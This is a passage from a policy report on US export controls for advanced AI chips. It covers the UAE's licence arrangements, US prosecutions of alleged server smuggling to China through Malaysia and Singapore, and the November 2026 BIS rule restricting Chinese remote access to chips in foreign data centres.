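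The official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names the same five countries and says BIS is adding them to "the current license requirements". The UAE already had a licence requirement, which the July rule had kept in force. For the most powerful chips, however, it depended on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS deleted in November. The UAE was no longer on the missile list by then, so BIS would have had to name it explicitly to keep the requirement.

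This probably explains the difference between the summaries. The requirement Holland & Knight describes is new in form, but a UAE company without approval needed a licence both before and after 19 November. The firm's phrase "involving only certain preapproved entities" is also stricter than the July wording, which covers the final recipient and the end users but not the companies between them.

The UAE exception is narrower than the one for the five newly added countries, where any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A small US cloud company outside the list of eight could import servers into Malaysia on those terms but would need BIS's approval or a licence to bring them to Abu Dhabi.

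In the November rule, BIS also requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives Chinese companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. This is an end-use control, and under the July rule, approved companies must still comply with such controls. G42 can therefore import chips without a licence but would need one to give Chinese companies that much computing power.

BIS warned that it might downgrade a country's export-control status if the country tolerated evasion. The threat matters more to the UAE than to Malaysia, because the UAE had gained a better status only four months earlier and could lose it in the same way.

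### Evidence that chips have reached China through the UAE

The public record has much less on the UAE than on Singapore or Malaysia. It contains no UAE case as prominent as Singapore's fraud charges, the seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport or the Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai, and none of those cases depends on a route through Dubai or Abu Dhabi.

The evidence that AI chips were diverted to China through the UAE is mostly suspicion. In January 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed source as saying that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been tracked out of Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The report gave no company, shipment or number of chips for the UAE. The intelligence warnings did name a company, G42, but they concerned what might happen to American technology it obtained and did not establish that it had sent Nvidia servers to China.

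BIS has not published evidence that would settle the question. Its July rule calls the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls and says US officials work closely with the authorities there to prevent diversion, but it gives no figures for inspections, seizures or refused shipments. Much of its justification rests on the UAE's military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, neither of which rules out a smuggling problem in the country's free zones.

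BIS described five countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. The UAE was not one of them, but this is weak evidence that its risk was lower, because BIS was choosing countries to add to the licence requirement and the UAE was already subject to it.

The small number of known cases could mean that licensing worked. A buyer seeking restricted chips had good reason to prefer Malaysia. Fewer chips may also have reached the UAE while Washington held up large licences. But Emirati officials have been reluctant to publicise export-control prosecutions, so the known cases may understate the total. The Pakistani procurement network shows that small UAE traders could still move other dual-use goods after the country reformed its law.

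### Why so much depends on a few companies

The best argument for the UAE model is that US officials know who is supposed to have most of the chips, because BIS approved the main recipients in advance. Malaysia's trade minister, by contrast, had to ask Washington for the importers' names. A large data centre run by a well-known company is easier to inspect than a series of trading companies that may each exist for only a year. The bargain also produced changes that a customs service could not have ordered, such as G42's break with its Chinese suppliers.

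Critics can reply that the same few companies supply much of the information about whether the bargain is working. Microsoft has a stake in G42 and sells cloud services with it, so reporting a breach could cost it money. The UAE government is not an independent check on G42 either. The company's chairman is the national security adviser, so an official who found servers missing would be reporting the problem to one of the most powerful people in the country.

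The threat to withhold chips also becomes harder to use as the campus grows. US companies will run data centres there, the UAE is investing in American data centres in return, and Washington wants the UAE's military help. Cutting off supplies over a few hundred missing servers would damage all these interests, and the UAE knows this. The threat of a smaller penalty, such as a cap on the next year's chips or compulsory inspections at G42's sites, would be more credible. BIS could attach such terms if it extends G42's approval beyond 6 April 2027.

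## US investigations and prosecutions of server smuggling

Once a server has left for a hub, the United States enforces its export rules mainly by prosecuting people it can find in the country, because US agents have no authority of their own to search a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur or arrest a trader in Singapore. In a joint statement in November 2026, the US Departments of Justice and Commerce counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

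Most of these cases involve the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes the EAR and allows prison sentences of up to 20 years. Some begin with a complaint, in which an investigator swears to the evidence, and others with an indictment by a grand jury. Both are accusations, so the conduct described below is alleged unless a defendant has pleaded guilty.

### The Earthmade case

Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and federal authorities arrested him two days later. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get controlled servers to China.

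Earthmade allegedly bought the servers from US manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 and gave the manufacturers documents that named permitted users outside China. Freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies' goods, took the servers to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, from which the servers went on to China. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence at the time, so only the manufacturers had to judge the documents.

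Prosecutors say Lui emailed an associate in January 2024 that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). The email included a compliance form in which the Malaysian company acknowledged that it could not send the servers to restricted destinations. Later that month, Lui allegedly ordered 27 of the servers from a US manufacturer for about $7.614 million, or $282,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) identifies the servers' chips as Nvidia H100s.

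The 27 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a notice on the packing list that they could not go to China without a licence. In March 2024 an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all of them had gone to a buyer in China.

The servers reached China despite the compliance form and the packing list, but both documents help prosecutors because they suggest that the people handling the order knew the rule. Courts in the Khan cases often struggled to establish what a supplier knew.

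The email to the Malaysian official is harder to explain because press accounts of the indictment do not name the official or give the email's purpose. Malaysia did not yet require a permit for such chips, so the official may have had no power to act. But if the email is genuine, someone in the Malaysian government heard about a diversion more than two years before the trade minister said his officials did not know who was importing the chips.

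Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). That is more than half the alleged value of the servers. The rest may have come in 2023 or from other payers. The source of the money was a warning sign, because a shipping company normally moves servers for customers and has little use for hundreds of its own.

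An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government. The account of the 27 servers mentions only a "China-based buyer", so it does not by itself support the official's broader allegation.

The public accounts do not cover what first led investigators to Earthmade. The investigators had emails and bank records, but the indictment came two and a half years after the 27 servers reached Malaysia. If the allegations are true, the buyer had probably been using the chips for much of that time.

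Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The combined maximum is 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. Prosecutors also want him to forfeit property that investigators seized. Press reports from the day after the arrest do not mention a plea, and the Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment.

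### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse people connected with the manufacturer itself. On 19 March 2026, they unsealed an indictment in New York against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the company, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it.

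Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to place orders with Super Micro. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they left for China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records to convince Super Micro that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

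According to the Department of Justice, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only amount the department specifically alleges went to China is at least $510 million worth, between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged*, for example, describes the charge as diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

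The full amount diverted could be much larger, because the defendants allegedly needed thousands of replicas to stand in for missing machines. One FBI official's figure of "hundreds of servers" seems too low, since $510 million would buy almost 1,300 even at $400,000 each. The rush in those few weeks may have been connected with the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May 2025 before BIS dropped it.

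As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

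For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. They used some of the dummies again when the Commerce Department came to inspect in December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, then packed the dummies in Super Micro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

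The department did not explain in its announcement how investigators got the recordings or whether the dummies fooled the inspectors. If they did, the deception lasted no more than about three months, until the indictment. But the servers allegedly diverted in the spring had already been gone for more than half a year when the inspection took place.

Matching serial numbers to sales records is a reasonable way to check a warehouse, but someone can defeat it by moving the stickers to other machines. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have shown that they did not work. That test takes time and electricity, though, and a buyer can say the data centre isn't ready. The unopened boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian site had posed a similar difficulty in 2024.

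Authorities arrested Liaw and Sun in California, but Chang was still a fugitive when the department announced the charges. Scannell reported that Liaw had been released on bail and Sun was in custody. Each defendant faces one count of conspiring to violate export controls, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, and one count each of conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry a maximum of five years each.

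Super Micro is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it. The company cut ties with them. Its independent directors hired a law firm and a consultancy to help investigate, and are also reviewing the company's export-compliance programme.

### ALX Solutions and the payment records

ALX Solutions was a smaller exporter in El Monte, also near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang used the company to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. ALX was founded shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chips.

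Investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites and found that ALX had made at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the companies that supposedly received the goods had paid for them. ALX instead received many payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

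This mismatch is useful evidence because investigators can find it without visiting the hub. Naming a freight forwarder as the recipient does not show who will use the chips, but a payment from someone else suggests where to look. Neither fact proves diversion, but together they gave investigators good reason to look further.

In December 2024 ALX also allegedly sent a falsely labelled shipment of chips that needed a licence for export to China. ALX had never applied for one. Investigators later searched the company's office and seized both defendants' phones. They found messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law, which could help prove that Geng and Yang knew the real destination.

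Both defendants were in California when the case began in August 2025. Yang was arrested and Geng surrendered the same day. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison. A judge ordered Geng released on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang and an arraignment for 11 September. Neither entered a plea at the first appearance, and the announcement, last updated in November 2025, does not report an outcome.

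### Checking the count of 17 defendants

The joint statement of November 2026 refers to six investigations but does not list them. Three more cases in the department's own announcements would bring the total to six.

In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the Department of Justice accuses Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to obtain controlled chips from a California hardware company and send them to China. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained controlled chips, and he allegedly signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China.

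The supplier asked questions before a compliance review in January 2024. Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026) recounts that English asked the supplier to copy Zheng and Kelly into their emails. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. English transferred more than $20 million that month as part payment. The allegation that the three men sought the chips for China does not establish that all 750 servers were delivered.

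The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes another case, in which four U.S. residents were accused in Florida of conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. In the last case, Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and authorities detained two other businessmen, according to the Department of Justice. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

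| Case | Defendants | Position when last reported in these announcements and press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | 2 people | One arrested, one surrendered |
| Florida exports | 4 people | All arrested |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 3 people, 1 company | Two people in custody; the company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro | 3 people | One on bail, one in custody, one a fugitive |
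| Order in a Thai company's name | 3 people | One arrested, two surrendered |
| Earthmade | 1 person | Arrested |
| Total | 16 people, 1 company | |

The total matches the official one if the Houston company counts as a defendant, which is normal in a criminal case. The match makes it likely that the two departments were referring to the same six cases.

The statement's reference to "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors depends heavily on the Super Micro case. The Earthmade and Thai cases together involve less than half a billion dollars, and the Thai figure is the value of an order. The three cases total just under $1 billion if the Super Micro case is counted at only $510 million.

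Only one of the 16 people, Chang, was beyond the reach of US authorities when the department announced the charges. The others included foreign citizens. Sun, a citizen of Taiwan, was arrested in California. Zheng is from Hong Kong, but he appeared before a judge in northern California the day after his arrest, so he was almost certainly arrested in the United States.

Nobody at Company-1 is a defendant in the Super Micro case, although its executives allegedly helped forge records. The two Malaysian shipping companies that paid Earthmade and the buyers in China are not on the list either. Some of these people may be cooperating, or prosecutors may have charged them in secret. Still, the public cases are mostly against sellers and brokers in the United States, and the official count is a poor guide to how many people took part abroad.

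### What US investigators need from a hub

Investigators first need access to the place where the servers should be. BIS officers cannot enter a foreign warehouse without permission, so a check needs the consent of the host government and, in practice, of the company. If the company refuses, BIS can restrict the company's future purchases, but it still does not know where the earlier servers went.

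Seeking consent for an inspection also tends to warn the company. Sun and the other broker allegedly prepared the dummy servers before the Commerce Department's inspection, so they must have known it was coming. A host government could reduce this problem by sending its own customs officers without notice, if its law lets them inspect the goods.

The export control officers BIS posts abroad to carry out such checks must also cover controlled products other than AI servers. The joint statement does not give the number of these officers, their budget or how many checks they complete each year, so readers cannot tell from its count of defendants how often BIS verifies what buyers say.

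Investigators then need records, and in the United States they can get court orders for emails, search an office and demand files from a supplier. US banks also hold evidence about foreign buyers who pay in dollars. Company-1's payments allegedly passed through banks in New York, which gave prosecutors there a connection to the case and a record of the payments.

American courts mostly cannot compel the production of documents that would show what happened inside a hub. In the Super Micro case, these would include the warehouse rental agreement, the logistics company's delivery records and any genuine leases. Foreign companies may hand over such documents voluntarily. Otherwise, the United States has to ask the host government to collect them, and that government decides what its law allows.

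US prosecutors seem to have needed less foreign help in these cases than German prosecutors did against Gotthard Lerch, one of Khan's suppliers. Much of the evidence against ALX was in its California office and US export files. The Earthmade indictment relies on emails and bank records, but it is unclear from accounts of the indictment whether any came from Malaysia. Prosecuting with little foreign help will work less well the more a smuggling operation relies on people and banks outside the United States.

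Arrest is the hardest step. To get a suspect from a hub, the United States would normally need to file a charge and request extradition, which usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia treats sending a chip to China without a US licence as a crime in itself, so this requirement is a serious obstacle.

Prosecutors could have a better chance if they can show that a suspect lied to a supplier for money, because fraud is a crime in both hubs. The charge of defrauding the United States in the Super Micro case may not help, because it can cover obstructing a US agency's work, and another country may have no equivalent offence.

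A hub can avoid these difficulties by prosecuting the suspect itself, as Singapore is doing in its server fraud cases. Washington then loses control over the charges and the timing. It may also have to send evidence abroad, which Singapore says US authorities have been slow to do in the case of Super Micro.

### Penalties on suppliers and listings of foreign companies

When the US government cannot reach a foreign middleman, it can still fine the American company that supplied him, bring criminal charges against it or restrict its exports. According to the joint statement, monetary penalties across all export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The statement does not give the amounts or the periods compared, and a few large settlements could account for much of the increase.

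A supplier linked to smuggling risks more than a fine. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that Super Micro's shares plummeted the day after the charges became public, even though the company was not a defendant. A large manufacturer also depends on Nvidia's chips and on customers who do not want an investigation to delay their orders. These risks are strong reasons for suppliers to give compliance staff real authority.

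Super Micro had a compliance team that was right to hold shipments, but senior people with an interest in sales could allegedly get around the team. According to Gerut (2026), the company had violated export-control rules before, and its experience of enforcement did not prevent the new allegations.

Whether Super Micro should face a penalty this time depends partly on how far it was a victim. Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do on the job if they act at least partly for its benefit. The indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of deceiving the compliance team, but also of generating sales for the company. A penalty could encourage other manufacturers to stop executives from overriding a hold, but it could also discourage them from reporting problems unless the government gives clear credit for reporting.

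Pressure on manufacturers is less direct when they sell through a reseller. The manufacturer of Earthmade's 27 servers had an American customer, and had to check beyond that customer to learn who would use the servers in Malaysia. A small reseller may have too little money for a large fine to matter, and its owner could start another company. For such owners, the prospect of prison matters more, if they live in the United States.

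BIS can add foreign companies to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. This requires less proof than a prosecution and does not need the host government's permission. Banks and customers may also choose to avoid a listed company.

But listing a company cannot recover a server that has already been diverted, and listings only work if BIS makes them. The Justice Department's announcement of the Super Micro charges did not name Company-1, so other manufacturers could not use it to check whether Company-1 was one of their customers. BIS could have made the name public by listing the company, but the December inspection and the indictment both came during the agency's long pause in new listings.

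A listing also hurts some companies more than others. Megaspeed had long data-centre contracts and large debts, which would be difficult to move to a new firm. A company that only buys servers and sends them on has much less to abandon. If prosecutors are right, Company-1 needed little more than a rented warehouse, false leases and the help of people inside its supplier.

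## The US licence rule of November 2026

In the smuggling cases, US prosecutors brought charges long after the servers had left for China. A licence requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the sale, but until November 2026 most sales of AI chips to Malaysian or Singaporean companies needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November. It also places restrictions on renting chips in foreign data centres to Chinese companies, a practice BIS had largely left unregulated.

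The rule is "interim final", so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the wording reflects a split between agencies over whether to issue the rule. Such a split would fit the treasury secretary's public complaint about Megaspeed.

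### The AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule formally replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The administration said in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it did not want to offshore the technology and wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". The Diffusion Rule set up three tiers of countries with different access to chips, as National Law Review explains. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models.

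The rule exempted small orders, so a customer could buy up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each year without a licence. The White House estimated this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it was abandoning the rule, saying that the requirements would have stifled American innovation (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Industry and US allies had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS then took 18 months to publish a replacement. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which parts of the old rule still mattered, because some parts restated earlier BIS guidance.

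In November 2026 BIS deleted the country tiers, the control on model weights and the worldwide licence requirement, but it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. A controlled chip made in Taiwan therefore stays under US jurisdiction after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026).

### Licences for five countries

Anyone who sends an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now needs a US licence unless an exemption applies. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Goods already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

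The requirement also covers sales inside each country, so a Malaysian trader needs US permission to sell a server to another company in Malaysia. If US investigators found an unlicensed sale, they could show a violation without proving that the server was going to China.

BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how far its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on what its government does. BIS proposed a similar link in 2007 with Country Group C.

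These terms are less favourable than those for many other countries. A&O Shearman reports a presumption of approval for destinations in the groups that brought Vietnam and Saudi Arabia under the chip controls in 2023. Approval is now less certain for a Malaysian-owned data centre than for a Vietnamese one.

Malaysia could strengthen its position by adding AI chips to its list of strategic items. Singapore's case is harder to judge because BIS could give more weight either to Singapore's server fraud prosecutions or to its refusal to enforce US controls.

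The main exemption is for recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The exporter must report these shipments to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Each report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Together with the licence applications, the reports should give Washington much of the list of importers that Malaysia's trade minister asked for on 1 December, though they will not cover chips that arrived before the rule.

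A monthly report also comes after the sale, so a smuggler who worked as fast as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did could finish before BIS received it. A false American end user would now be the obvious cover story, though BIS would at least have a named company to check.

Smugglers can also move to a country outside the five the rule covers. The commerce secretary may add destinations after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Before the rule appeared, The Information had reported that it would also cover Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but neither is among the five. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Stan lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations as the possible responses.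 Import restrictions could hurt companies that have nothing to do with chips, so they would put more pressure on a government but be harder to justify.

### Chips that leave and chips that stay

The licence requirement for the five countries mainly targets diversion, but a Chinese company can get the same computing power without moving the server. It can upload its data to a Malaysian data centre, train a model there and download the result.

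An inspector who visits a data centre may discover that a diverted server is missing. But a rented server remains at its documented location, so inspectors can only find out who is using it from customer contracts, payments or network records.

Renting was also safer for the customer. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips if they could apparently rent the same computing power legally, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Before the rule took effect, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

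Singh also reports a post on X in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, the companies could have used rented chips abroad, diverted chips in China, or both.

Restricting rental creates a problem for BIS because it makes smuggled servers more valuable. The rule therefore has to cover both rental and shipments. Restricting rental alone would probably push some Chinese customers back towards diversion, while they could still take the easier option of renting if only shipments were controlled.

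### How many chips it takes

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China.

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips, and 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758. National Law Review gives the equivalents for other hardware:

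| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". At the prices in Megaspeed's records, 95 servers with eight H100s each would cost about $23 million, and four GB300 racks about $13 million. The largest H100 order by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was for 2,362 servers, which would be about 25 times the threshold if each held eight chips. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 H100 servers draw only about one megawatt.

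The threshold is less than half of the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance, which limited what one customer could buy in a year without a licence. But the threshold applies to the total computing power that a data centre provides to all its Chinese and other D:5 customers, regardless of when it bought the chips.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", sites that share work and resources as a single system, even if the links between them are only digital. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Without links between the sites, it would struggle to train one large model on all the chips together, but it could still use them to run existing models or do many smaller jobs.

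BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as tools that rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The exporter has to report the arrangement, and the system must not generate new content. The exemption protects a large and ordinary line of business, but compliance will be hard to check because chips that rank videos can also train a chatbot.

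The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that a chip installed there has not been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting it.

### What sellers and data centres have to find out

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 200 H100 servers to a data centre in Japan. The new destination requirement does not apply, but BIS still expects the seller to obtain information on the centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers.

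If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is stricter than accepting a signed end-user statement. But a data centre could still get the servers by giving a convincing false answer, as buyers in the Singapore and US cases allegedly did.

The questions extend past the data centre's direct customers. If a Japanese company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company's indirect use counts. A server maker may have no contract with the Japanese company, and it is even less likely to learn about that company's clients.

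The control still applies after delivery. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers must warn recipients that they will need a licence if they later provide Chinese or other D:5 customers with computing power above the threshold. BIS treats that change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the server has not moved. The operator is responsible even if another company imported the chips. WilmerHale adds that data centres run by US companies get no exemption from this part of the rule.

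Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both think it probably means the threshold of 12 million.

The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have foreign foundries make them. Foundries and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled data-centre chip if its designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, certain countries, including the five newly covered ones. Without this change, a Chinese designer could have placed its order through a Singapore company. The provision also affects companies with no known connection to smuggling. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers without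 BIS approval.

### The rental of chips before November 2026

BIS says some of these rentals already required a licence. A provision from 2023 restricts shipments "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Many companies took this to mean shipments in which such an entity would receive or own the chips. BIS now says the provision "is not, and has never been limited" in this way. It considers a shipment to have also been for a Chinese company if that company paid for it, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power.

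The older provision therefore depends on the share of a data centre that a Chinese customer uses, while the new threshold is an absolute amount. A data centre that rents 60 of its 100 H100s to a Chinese company is far below the new threshold, but the older provision, as BIS reads it, could cover it. A centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies is above the new threshold of 12 million TPP, although the rented share is below half.

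BIS tells companies that broke the 2023 provision to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition was there all along. For years BIS had advised cloud companies that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. BIS can reply that its advice concerned the service, whereas the 2023 provision concerned the shipment of the chips. That distinction is logical, but a data-centre operator could easily have missed it. BIS would therefore have trouble showing that the operator knowingly broke the law.

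The argument could apply to Megaspeed and its main recorded customer, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. If Apex's deposits indirectly paid for the servers, or if Apex used most of the computing power in a data centre, BIS could argue that Megaspeed's subsidiary needed a licence to import them. Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted restricted chips, but under that argument, importing the servers without a licence would be a violation even if no chip left Malaysia.

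### Whether Congress authorised the control

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Critics argue that renting out computing power is none of these, since the customer never receives the hardware.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of US-controlled technology through the internet or cloud services. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that it applies where the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Two Republicans and two Democrats backed a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill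 had not become law when BIS issued its rule, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the outgoing Congress does not enact it.

BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. This is awkward for the government, although Congress can also pass a law to remove doubts about a power an agency already has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as an attempt to clarify US authority over foreigners who remotely use chips in the United States. The November rule does not cover those chips.

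BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the text of the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The claim is fairly strong for new shipments, because an exporter needs a licence to send hardware that it knows someone will use in a restricted way, and export laws have long restricted goods by end use.

The legal case for requiring a licence is weaker for a data centre that was already serving Chinese customers on 19 November. Such a centre ships nothing and may not have changed how it uses its chips, so it is hard to say what it has transferred. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licence would lift. BIS threatens operators without a licence only with "future export restrictions", which it could probably impose without proving a past violation, for example by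 putting an operator on the Entity List. A data centre that will need new chips may therefore prefer to apply for a licence, even if it thinks it would win in court.

### Industry's objections and the first reactions

The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Chinese companies that cannot rent Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones. DeepSeek already plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Singh, while other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's software.

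John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited for years and would help protect America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Both sides could be right over different periods. If remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power, losing much of it would hurt Chinese companies before domestic factories could replace the chips, but it would also bring those factories more customers. DeepSeek was already turning to Huawei before the rule took effect, so BIS could not have prevented the shift simply by leaving rental unrestricted.

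Data centres and their suppliers have more immediate complaints about cost and uncertainty. Holland & Knight describe a significant new compliance burden for companies throughout the supply chain. Morrison Foerster recommend that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A higher threshold would exempt many small operators, but it would also let Chinese companies rent more computing power before anyone reviewed an application.

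Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's summary of a 12 November Reuters report. Early contracts may gain them only a few months, because existing arrangements above the threshold also need a licence by February.

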